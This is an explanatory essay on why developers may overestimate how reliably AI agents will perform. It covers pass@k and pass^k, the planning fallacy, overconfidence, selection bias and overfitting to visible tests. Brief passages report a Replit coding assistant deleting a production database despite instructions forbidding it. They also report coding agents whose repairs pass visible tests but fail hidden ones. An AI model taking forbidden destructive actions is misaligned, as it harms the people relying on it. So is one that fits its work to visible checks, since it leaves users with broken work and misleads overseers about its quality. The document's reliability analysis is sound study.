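# Do Developers Overestimate How Reliable Their AI Agents Will Be, and How Can the Forecast Be Corrected?

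## What does it mean to predict an agent's reliability before launch?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps and acts outside the conversation, for example by editing files, filling in web forms or changing database records. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Before a company gives an agent real work, its developers form an estimate of how often it will get that work wrong. The estimate may be a number in a launch document or only a sense that the agent is ready. If these estimates tend to be too optimistic, companies launch agents too early and give them too much freedom, and users suffer much of the harm.

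A developer here is any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, as defined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by Yoshua Bengio and others. This includes both the laboratory that trains a model and the shop that uses it to handle returns. Deployment is the use of the agent by real users on real tasks after launch. A run is one attempt at one task from start to finish, and the failure rate is the share of runs, on a stated mix of tasks, that do not meet a stated success criterion.

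Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that this definition assumes an agreed meaning of failure, a known distribution of the demands that the system will meet (its "operational profile"), and limits on the conditions in which it will work. Nobody has settled any of these for agents in general, so a developer has to settle them case by case for a forecast to have a definite meaning.

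### The same agent, several failure rates

Suppose an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop tells a customer that the money is on its way, but the payments system shows no refund. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that test agents, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of what the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state of the world when it stopped). Judged by its outcome, this run failed, even if the transcript sounds good.

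In the guide's example refund test, the agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of 100 or less, send a confirmation, close the ticket and finish within ten turns. A second language model then grades the conversation for empathy, clear explanation and whether the agent's answers are based on the policy it looked up. Two developers can review the same thousand conversations and correctly report very different failure rates if one checks only for the payment and the other checks the whole list.

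Published tests also differ in what they count as success. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A run passes if the final database matches the one correct result and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. They concede that a run can pass and still break the shop's rules, for instance if the agent issues a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, any wrong extra change fails the run, and so does a software fault outside the agent's control. Counting those faults matches what a customer experiences, but a developer might reasonably object that it measures the surrounding software rather than the agent.

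A lax criterion can hide expensive mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages. A test that checked only whether the customer received a prompt, clear answer would have counted that conversation as a success.

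An agent's reliability also depends on its mix of tasks. In a hypothetical case, the refund agent succeeds on 98% of simple returns and 60% of awkward ones, such as a part refund on an order paid with two cards. If nine requests in ten are simple, it fails about 6% of the time. If half are awkward, the same agent fails 21% of the time. Real scores also vary with the type of task. In the *τ-bench* tests, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024 but long since superseded, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

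### One attempt or several

An agent can respond differently to the same request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a refund agent that approves three of five identical requests and denies the other two. Whether that agent "can" handle the request depends on how many attempts count and how many must succeed. Researchers use two measures, which move in opposite directions.

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits jobs like programming, where someone can run several attempts and keep the one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed, for jobs like customer service, where every attempt reaches a real person. With one attempt the two are equal. With n recorded runs of a task, c of them successful, the standard estimates are

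$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which the tester then averages over tasks. The formulas simply count subsets. Five runs contain ten possible pairs. If approval was the right answer and the agent approved three times, then three of the ten pairs hold two successes and one pair holds none, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%.

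An average success rate does not determine either measure, because it leaves out how the failures fall across tasks. Here are two agents that both average 80%:

| | Every task succeeds 80% of the time | Four fifths of tasks always succeed, the rest always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes in a row (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |

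The 33% is 0.8 to the fifth power. The agent in the right-hand column is much easier to manage, because once the developer finds out which fifth of requests it cannot handle, staff can take those over. The agent in the middle column might fail on any request, and a customer who makes five requests will probably see at least one failure.

Real agents tend to fall between the columns. GPT-4o scored 61% on the *τ-bench* shop tasks, but only about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts at a task. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have been almost certain to succeed on some tasks and almost certain to fail on others. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a pass^k well below pass@k means that success depends heavily on chance variation between attempts.

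Two cautions apply when a developer turns these measures into a forecast. First, *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeat each of 25 banking tasks eight times, states that pass^k gives the chance of k fresh successes only if the attempts are independent and the set-up stays the same. That condition can easily fail after launch, for instance when one outage makes hundreds of runs fail together. Second, if all recorded runs of a task succeed, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not establish a true success rate of 100%. As the table shows, an agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will succeed in five runs out of five about a third of the time.

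### Four dimensions of reliability

Even a carefully specified failure rate leaves out information that matters to a launch decision. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and found the same four concerns under different names.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcomes, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Of the two 80% agents above, the one that always fails the same tasks scores 1 and the other scores 0.36. They also track whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run.

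Robustness is how well an agent's performance holds up when conditions change, such as when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in a new order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of the test's wording, "cancel my subscription". The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1.

Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success. It has two parts. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reports 70% for everything and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration and is useless for deciding which refunds a person should check. (Predictability in this sense concerns the agent's estimate of its own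 success. The developer's estimate, before launch, is a separate matter.)

Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often the agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm follows. A refund agent that skips the identity check has broken a rule even if it is talking to the right customer. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes among many harmless runs. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the list.

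The four can change independently of one another and of accuracy. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, accuracy has risen faster than reliability. A developer might therefore forecast the refund agent's failure rate quite well and still be badly surprised by which customers it fails or how much damage a failure does.

### Two ways to forecast, two ways to be wrong

A developer who takes the inside view builds a forecast from the details of the project. The team has read the transcripts, fixed the bug with split payments and tightened the instructions, so it expects the agent to fail on 3% of requests. To take the outside view, the team sets those details aside at first and looks at how similar projects turned out. Suppose the firm has launched ten customer-service agents before, and their failure rates in the first month ran from 4% to 22%. Those ten launches are the reference class,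 the set of past cases with which the team compares the new one. If eight of the ten agents failed on more than 5% of requests, the base rate for missing a 5% target, meaning the frequency of that outcome in the class, is 80%. Choosing the class takes judgement, because the refund agent also belongs to other classes, such as all refund agents or all agents that run on the same model.

People who forecast their own projects by thinking through the details of the work often predict something close to the best case, even though similar projects have usually gone worse. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguish errors that earlier research had often treated as the same. Overestimation is expecting a better result than the one that occurs, as when a student thinks he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overprecision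 is being too sure of an estimate, whether it is too high or too low. For example, when researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time.

A developer can make one of these errors, overestimation or overprecision, without the other. Suppose a developer predicts a 5% failure rate, with a range of 1% to 20%, and the actual rate is 12%. The developer overestimated the agent's reliability, but the result fell within the range. Another developer predicts 10% for each of four launches, with a range of 9% to 11%, and the actual rates are 4%, 7%, 13% and 16%. These predictions were right on average, but every result fell outside the range. Overestimation can be corrected by raising the predicted failure rate, and overprecision by widening the range.

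The question asked determines whether the two errors can be distinguished. Moore and Healy note that most studies of overestimation asked people how sure they were of a single answer, where too much confidence is both errors at once. The same would be true if a developer were asked whether the next run will succeed. Distinguishing the errors requires a forecast of the failure rate over a whole set of tasks, with a range around it.

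### Belief, test score and public claim

People often treat three different things as the developer's estimate of an agent's reliability: what the developer privately expects, what a pre-launch test shows, and what the company tells the public. Any one of them can be too favourable while the other two are accurate.

Suppose the refund agent will fail on 12% of real requests. The team's test might accurately show 12%, but the team is too optimistic and assumes that a last round of fixes will bring the rate down to 3%. Alternatively, the test might show 4% because the simulated customers always have their order number ready, while an experienced engineer discounts the result and correctly expects 12%. This test has a test-to-deployment gap, a difference between the failure rate in testing and the failure rate in use. The test and the belief might also both be right while the sales page is wrong.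 For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts at every task has a pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) of 99.97%, which a marketing department could advertise as "solves over 99% of cases".

To show that a developer overestimated an agent's reliability, we need evidence of what the developer expected. If an agent performs worse for customers than its benchmark score suggested, that is evidence about the benchmark, but we learn little about the developer's expectations unless the developer relied on the score. Incidents are even weaker evidence. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The failure was serious, but we can't tell from it whether Replit's engineers had expected such a thing once in a hundred runs or once in a million.

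Public claims are the easiest of the three to collect, but they are incomplete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Only nine reported results on capability benchmarks. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23, though companies may have run tests they never published. Such an index doesn't cover developers' private expectations. To observe those, someone has to get developers to write down an expected failure rate and a range before launch, along with the success criterion, task mix and number of attempts, and then count the actual failures.

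## Why might builders expect too much of what they build?

Most of what psychologists know about how people forecast their own work comes from asking them when they will finish it. Their explanations for optimism sound plausible for AI developers too, but some apply better than others when the forecast is of a failure rate rather than a finishing date.

### A forecast that left out the record

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making that he began writing with a team in Israel in the 1970s. After a year of Friday meetings, they had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar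 teams had fared. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't recall one that had taken less than seven years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

A few minutes earlier, Fox's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then, the education ministry had lost interest.

This is weak evidence because it covers one project, Fox gave his figures from memory, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the more pessimistic forecast a fluke. It is still useful because Fox knew the record but didn't connect it with the forecast. A developer who has watched four agents disappoint their customers could make the same mistake by forecasting the fifth agent's performance from its bug list.

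*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977; journal version 1979) named the planning fallacy and traced it to neglect of the outside view. Someone planning a building pictures the work and sees no particular reason to expect a strike, a late delivery or freak weather. Each is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen may be large. Adding a margin for delays rarely helps enough, because people start from the original figure and don't move far from it.

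Kahneman and Tversky thought that people are more likely to neglect how similar cases turned out when they know their own case in detail and are intensely involved in it. Both are true of an engineer who has spent months reading an agent's transcripts. Bent Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, describes a related habit, in which planners see their project as unique and conclude that they can learn little from others. Developers of AI agents are sometimes right that their project is unique, since a new model can behave quite differently from the last one. But the earlier launches that went badly probably also used better models than the ones before them.

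### What people think about while predicting

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested these ideas in five studies of university students. They first telephoned 37 psychology students nearing the end of an honours thesis. Each student gave a best guess of when they would submit it, along with the dates they would expect if everything went as well as it possibly could and as poorly as it possibly could.

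| | Average, in days from the call | Students who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual submission | 55.5 | |

The actual average leaves out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so it understates how long the group took. The worst-case row shows that more than half of the students missed a date that was supposed to allow for everything going wrong, so their ranges were too narrow as well as too optimistic.

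Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between their best guesses and their actual finish dates. If developers' forecasts are similar, a developer could rank five agents correctly by reliability but underestimate all five failure rates.

To check whether the students had only said what sounded good, Buehler and colleagues asked another 104 students about tasks they meant to complete within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They told some of these students that the purpose was to compare predictions with results, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average the students were 74% sure of finishing their school tasks by the predicted time, but they finished only 37% of them by then. They seem to have believed their predictions, although they had little to gain by saying anything else.

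Buehler and colleagues then had students think aloud while predicting when they would complete an assignment. About 74% of the thoughts were about the future and 7% were about past experience. Nearly all the thoughts about the future were plans for getting the work done, and only 3% of all thoughts were about what might go wrong.

When asked, the students could remember missing earlier predictions. They tended to attribute those misses to temporary causes specific to the occasion, more so than when they explained a friend's lateness. Software teams can reason the same way. A team might say that its last agent failed because the payments provider changed its interface. Even if that is true and the team has fixed the problem, something else could change.

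Reminding people of the past was not enough to correct their optimism. In a fourth study, 123 students had to complete a one-hour computer tutorial within one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group predicted their finishing times without any prompting. A second group first described how early or late they usually finished such assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this tutorial if they kept to their usual habits, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

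| | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled the past and applied it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Only the third group lost its optimistic bias. But its individual predictions were no more accurate, because overly pessimistic predictions now balanced overly optimistic ones. The study also can't establish whether the students' own history made the difference or whether writing any pessimistic story would have worked as well. A firm that launches many agents might still value unbiased predictions, since it plans staff and insurance for all of them together. The benefit is less clear for a single launch.

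Outsiders were too pessimistic on average. Buehler and colleagues gave other students information about the unprompted group and asked them to predict when each person would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the people doing the task predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. Almost half of the observers mentioned the other person's past record, compared with about 2% of the people themselves, and observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. Even so, they were no more accurate overall. So when an outside reviewer expects more failures than the builder does, the actual number may well fall between their forecasts.

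Teams build most agents, and working as a team may not curb optimism. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two later studies in which Buehler and other colleagues followed hundreds of business students and found that groups were even more optimistic about finishing times than individuals.

### From finishing times to failure rates

All of these experiments measured time. In a 2003 *Harvard Business Review* article, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman extended the planning fallacy to include underestimating costs and risks and overestimating benefits. Flyvbjerg considers the narrow and broad ideas so different in scope that he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed calling the broad one the "planning fallacy writ large". The thesis students' late submissions are evidence for the narrow version, but a forecast that an agent will fail on only 3% of refund requests falls under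 the broad one.

It is reasonable to extend the explanation from delays to errors, because someone who imagines the work going smoothly will leave out obstacles that cause either. However, a student who predicts a finishing date also controls it, and can put the work off. In the study of essays and bicycles, finishing times for school tasks followed the deadlines closely, while predictions hardly did. Some of the apparent forecasting error may therefore be procrastination, which has no counterpart in an agent's failure rate.

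Unlike the students, who couldn't write the same thesis a thousand times to see how long it took, a developer can run an agent on a thousand test requests before launch. Optimism then has less influence on the forecast, but it can still affect what the developer assumes about whatever the test left out, such as the effect of last-minute fixes, customers who behave strangely, or a slow database on a busy day.

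It is also unclear whether a developer resembles the student or the observer. Like the observer, the developer only watches while the agent does the refunds. But the developer has plans for improving the agent, knows it in detail and badly wants it to work, all of which Buehler and colleagues associated with people predicting their own tasks. I think a firm that buys a finished agent and tests it is more like the observer than the developer is.

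Another weakness of the evidence for the wide version is that much of it comes from railways, tunnels and other large projects, whose promoters had strong reasons to make the figures look good. The experiments that leave little room for such motives measured only time. Flyvbjerg objects that the experimenters mostly studied students in simple laboratory tasks. He is partly right, because the participants were students, but a thesis is a real project with real consequences. Either way, there is less direct evidence that people are honestly too optimistic about how well a finished product will perform than about when it will be ready.

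### Many steps that must all go right

Another explanation does not need to be extended in this way, because it is already about how systems with many parts fail. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. When the seven-draw bet instead paid for at least one red from a bag that was 10% red, most preferred the single draw from the half-red bag, although the seven draws had a 52% chance of winning.

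Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, explained both choices by anchoring. People start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust too little for the number of draws. They therefore overestimate the chance that everything in a series will go right, and underestimate the chance that at least one part of a complex system will fail. The marble bets show the direction of the error but not its size, since the odds differed by only two percentage points. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, found signs that people use different strategies for such judgments, so anchoring may not fully explain these errors.

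An agent that completes a long task is in the position of someone drawing marbles. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the errors are independent of one another, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n, \qquad 0.99^{50} \approx 0.605.$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails on about four in ten 50-step tasks. To succeed on 95% of them, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right. A developer who sees almost every step go well, and cautiously forecasts that the agent will complete 90% of these tasks, is still far too optimistic.

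Real agents break both assumptions. They can notice a mistake and repair it. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, and the repairs don't cause new ones, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

Errors also cluster. An awkward request may cause trouble at many steps, while a simple one causes none. The following hypothetical agents all have 99% success per step in testing, and all have to complete 50 steps:

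| Assumption | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no repairs | 61% |
| Independent errors, half of them repaired | 78% |
| Independent errors, nine in ten repaired | 95% |
| No repairs, and all errors fall in a tenth of tasks, where steps succeed 90% of the time | 90% |
| Independent errors, no repairs, but success per step drops to 98% in the second half of a long task | 47% |

When errors cluster, more tasks succeed, because a task that has already failed cannot fail again. If nothing is repaired, an average success rate of 99% per step could mean completing anywhere from 50% of tasks (if no task contains two errors) to 99% (if all the errors fall in the same few tasks). The last row shows the opposite effect. The developer measured the steps in short tests, but the agent does worse late in a long job, perhaps because an early misreading has muddled what follows. Some errors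 are also hard to repair. An agent can correct a draft reply, but it can't easily take back a refund that has reached the wrong customer.

The 60% figure illustrates an arithmetic mistake and is not a forecast for any real agent. The mistake matters most when a developer estimates an agent's reliability from its parts, reasoning that if one tool works 99% of the time and another works 98% of the time, the whole should be fine. A developer who has counted successes on complete tasks avoids it, because there are no separate rates to multiply. But that developer can still make the same mistake at launch, when the agent's success also depends on the login service and payments system working and on the customer describing the problem correctly.

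### Hard tasks and easy tasks

In Moore and Healy's 2008 account of overconfidence, people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, for a reason unrelated to vanity. Someone who has just taken a quiz doesn't know their exact score, so they combine their impression of how it went with what they expected beforehand. That expectation pulls their estimate up if the quiz was harder than usual and down if it was easier.

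In its simplest form the estimate is a weighted average:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{evidence} + (1-w) \times \text{prior expectation}.$$

Suppose a developer expects agents of this kind to succeed 85% of the time and gives equal weight to that expectation and the result of a small test. If the test correctly shows a 55% success rate on awkward refunds, the developer forecasts 70%, which is 15 points too optimistic. If it correctly shows 99% on simple returns, the same developer forecasts 92%, which is 7 points too pessimistic.

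This explanation transfers easily to agents because it requires only imperfect information and a prior expectation, no matter whose performance is being judged. If it is right, developers will overrate their agents mainly on long, unusual or messy tasks, and whether the overall forecast is too high will depend on how many of those tasks customers bring. More testing raises w and shrinks the error, but only for the kinds of task tested. While models improve this fast, a developer whose expectations date from last year's models could easily underestimate a new agent.

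Kahneman and Tversky also argued that people's predictions are too extreme, whereas Moore and Healy describe estimates that lie too close to the average. Both can be true of the same forecaster, because the first account groups cases by how impressive they seemed and the second by how hard they really are. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 19 in 20 others and therefore expects its sales to be in the top 5%. Sales are hard to predict, so a better forecast would be closer to the sales of an average book. Similarly, many of the agents that impressed their developers most will disappoint, since luck contributed to the impression. Moore and Healy's account implies that many of the hardest tasks will look easier than they are. The editor's mistake may be more worrying for a launch decision, because firms tend to launch the agents that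 impressed them.

### Honest optimism or deliberate overstatement

These explanations assume that forecasters believe their forecasts, but Flyvbjerg has argued for two decades that on big projects they often don't. When Lovallo and Kahneman published their article, he replied that they had underestimated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started, which he calls strategic misrepresentation. In one example he collected, a consultant asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out low, and the engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

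Flyvbjerg argued, in part, that if planners were merely optimistic, experts should have learned from the long record of overruns by now. Kahneman and Lovallo answered that there are several reasons to doubt that experts learn so well, and Fox's behaviour over the textbook is a fair example. After further discussions with Kahneman, Flyvbjerg concluded that optimism and misrepresentation both cause overruns. In his view, optimism dominates when little is at stake, and misrepresentation matters more as money and political pressure increase.

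Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, set out the joint account. Honest error thrives where forecasters get little clear feedback. Deception thrives where the person making the forecast gains from a rosy one and the person relying on it can't check. That gives four situations:

| | Forecaster gains from accuracy | Forecaster gains from a rosy forecast |
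|---|---|---|
| Frequent, clear feedback | Weather forecasters, who show little bias | Computer-game companies, which keep announcing release dates that they miss |
| Rare or unclear feedback | Owners of small firms, a third of whom regard success as certain although over 80% of such ventures fail | Large rail projects, where both causes operate |

AI developers belong in different cells. A firm that builds an agent for its own accounts department bears the losses from the agent's mistakes, so it has good reason to want a true failure rate. A firm that sells agents is closer to the right-hand column. It knows its test results better than the buyer does, and it may close the sale months before the buyer has counted the failures. When something goes wrong, the model's maker, the firm that built the agent and the customer who configured it can each blame the others. Flyvbjerg and colleagues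 list all three conditions (unequal information, different time horizons and blurred accountability) as sources of deception in public works.

Developers could get excellent feedback on their agents, since a busy agent may complete thousands of tasks a day. But the quality of that feedback depends on how well someone checks the work. If nobody compares what the agent told customers with what it did in the database, the developer will learn mostly from complaints. By the time a clear record exists, the firm may have changed the agent's underlying model.

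Flyvbjerg and colleagues support their deception account by comparing railways with roads. Planners underestimated the costs of rail projects about twice as badly as those of roads. They also forecast about twice as many rail passengers as turned up, while road traffic forecasts showed no such bias. Rail projects usually compete with one another for limited government money, whereas road money tends to arrive as a block. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of error for a quarter of the rail projects and none of the road projects. These differences fit deception well, but the comparison isn't a clean test, because authorities build roads more often than railways, so road planners also get more practice.

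Incentives differ less among process plants. The same companies own both ordinary plants and plants that use new technology, yet Flyvbjerg and colleagues report better forecasts for the ordinary ones, so experience seems to matter even when motives stay the same. This comparison may suit AI agents better than the railways do, because many agents are the first of their kind for the firm that builds them.

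Asking developers why their forecasts missed won't show whether they believed them. Honest optimists don't know that they are optimists, and Flyvbjerg notes that forecasters hardly ever name optimism as a main cause of their errors. A sealed forecast would be more useful. Before launch, each developer would privately write down a failure rate, with a payment for accuracy and a promise that neither managers nor customers will see it. If the sealed forecasts are about right but the published figures are too good, the firm has overstated its agents' reliability. The developers believed what they said if their sealed forecasts are as optimistic as the published ones and they lose money on them.

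An engineer from another team could make a sealed forecast from the same test results. If the builders expect far fewer failures than the outsider does, and the actual rate is closer to the outsider's forecast, the builders' involvement is a likely cause of their error. If both forecasts are wrong by the same amount, and mainly on the hard tasks, Moore and Healy's account fits better.

Incentives can also change what people sincerely believe, which makes the result harder to interpret. Flyvbjerg cites an experiment in which people who had been made to feel powerful underestimated how long a task would take more than others did. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch might therefore write a sealed forecast that is honest but over-optimistic. To detect this, someone would have to compare sealed forecasts for similar agents from people with a lot to gain and people with nothing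 to gain.

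## How can an honest test overstate reliability?

A developer with none of these biases could report every test result accurately and still expect too few failures because of how the team picked the agent, chose the test tasks or counted the successes. The evidence for this is about test scores rather than developers' forecasts, but an unbiased developer with no other information would use the test score as the forecast.

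A test score can differ from the success rate in use for two reasons:

$$\text{score} - \text{success rate in use} = \text{luck} + \text{bias}.$$

Luck is the error that comes from which tasks and runs happened to be in the test. Its typical size (the standard deviation) is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for an agent that succeeds with probability p on each of n independent tasks. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, this error is typically 4 percentage points with 100 tasks and 0.4 points with 10,000. Bias is the average error, which adding more tasks of the same kind does not reduce.

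### Launching the best of twenty versions

Teams usually test several combinations of models, instructions and tools, and launch whichever does best. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of the refund agent, each on its own 100 tasks, and every version truly succeeds on 80% of requests. Most versions will score between 76% and 84%, but the highest of the 20 scores will be about 87% on average. The team will then expect the version it launches to fail on about 13% of requests, when its true failure rate is 20%.

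Each of the 20 scores was an unbiased estimate. If the team had picked one version in advance, that version would have had less than a 5% chance of scoring 87% or more. The bias came from keeping the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed more generally that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if no single estimate is biased. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) works out the mathematics for candidates that are all equally good, where the whole excess must come from selection.

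The excess grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the size of the test. These are the average top scores when every version truly succeeds 80% of the time:

| Versions compared | 100 tasks each | 400 tasks each | 1,600 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 82% | 81% |
| 20 | 87% | 84% | 82% |
| 100 | 89% | 85% | 82% |

Real versions differ in quality, which weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options and measured how far the chosen option's estimate exceeded its true value on average, in units of the typical error of one estimate. After correcting a mistake in the simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported an average overestimate of 0.85 units when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one unit apart (the original paper had 0.22), and 0.07 when they are three units apart. On a 100-task test, one unit is about 4 points,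 so a team choosing among three versions whose true scores are spaced 4 points apart would still overestimate the winner by about 2 points.

The effect is also weaker if all the versions are tested on the same 100 tasks, because part of their luck is then shared. An easy batch of tasks makes every version look better than it is, but doesn't help one version beat another.

A fixed launch standard doesn't prevent the problem. Suppose the company launches only agents that score at least 85%. A version that truly succeeds 80% of the time has a 13% chance of passing. If the team tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 94%.

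A larger test helps here, but it is an expensive cure, since the team needs four times as many tasks to halve the excess. It is cheaper to choose the winner on the first 100 tasks and then run it on 100 new ones. The second score will be 80% on average, because nobody selected the version for its luck on those tasks. Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the simplest case, the estimate is again a weighted average of the evidence (the version's score) and the prior expectation (here the average of all the versions), and the weight on the score is

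$$w = \frac{s_{\text{true}}^2}{s_{\text{true}}^2 + s_{\text{luck}}^2},$$

where the two s terms are the typical sizes of the true differences between versions and of luck. If the versions truly differ by about 3 points and luck is 4 points, a version that scored 87% when the average was 80% gets an estimate of 82.5%. It is still the best choice on the evidence. Its score just isn't a good forecast.

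### Fixing the failures the team can see

After a test, engineers usually read the failures and fix them. Say the refund agent fails 20 of its 100 test conversations. The engineers add an instruction to ask for a receipt when a customer mentions a gift card, another for orders split across two cards, and so on, until the agent passes 98. Some of these fixes will help real customers and others will work only for the wording in one test conversation, but both kinds raise the score equally. Development cases are test tasks that the engineers can see and use to improve the agent, while held-out cases are tasks they don't see until the agent is frozen.

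*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap with the agent in the developer's position. The researchers gave coding agents 119 repair tasks from 98 scientific software projects. An agent could see and run public tests while it worked. After it submitted its repair, the researchers ran private tests that varied properties such as data size, boundary values and input order. They also removed each project's version history so that the agent couldn't look up the real fix.

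| Model behind the agent | Average public score | Average private score | Tasks where every private test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 75% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 76% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 66% | 35% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94% | 64% | 32% |
| Nex N2 | 93% | 62% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 98% | 61% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 52% | 14% |

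The public scores are almost useless as a forecast, because an agent that can keep working until the visible tests pass will usually score high on them. GPT-5.6-sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-flash had identical public scores, but the share of tasks they fully repaired ranged from 24% to 40%. A 98% score is a similarly poor forecast if a team kept fixing its refund agent until it reached that score.

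Only part of the gap seems to come from fitting repairs to the public tests, because the private tests were also meant to be more thorough. Xu and colleagues attributed only 13 of GPT-5.6-sol's 71 failures, and two of Claude Opus 5's 62, to poor exploration or repairs that treated the visible symptom. More often, the agent had misunderstood the science, missed another part of the program that needed changing, or written a repair that didn't extend to new conditions. In those cases, the public tests didn't check for the fault. Both problems mislead the developer. Hiding test cases prevents fitting, but shallow tests need better cases.

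Adding development cases helps somewhat, because engineers can't write a special instruction for each of 10,000 conversations. But a hundred held-out cases can be a better guide to how the agent will perform with new customers than a thousand that the team has already worked through. Each time the team changes the agent in response to held-out failures, however, some of those held-out cases become development cases.

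### Passing once

Running each task once gives an unbiased estimate of the average success rate on those tasks, but it misleads a developer who treats one pass as proof that the agent can do the task. If every task has an 80% chance of success, the agent will pass about four fifths of them on the first run, and the team will list those as tasks it can do. About a fifth of the listed tasks will fail the next time.

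Rabanser and colleagues measured how much of an agent's unreliability goes undetected in a single run. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The two benchmarks were GAIA, whose 165 tasks require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps, and the airline part of *τ-bench*. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with the setting that controls deliberate randomness at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then gave each agent five rewordings of every task, made its tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data it received.

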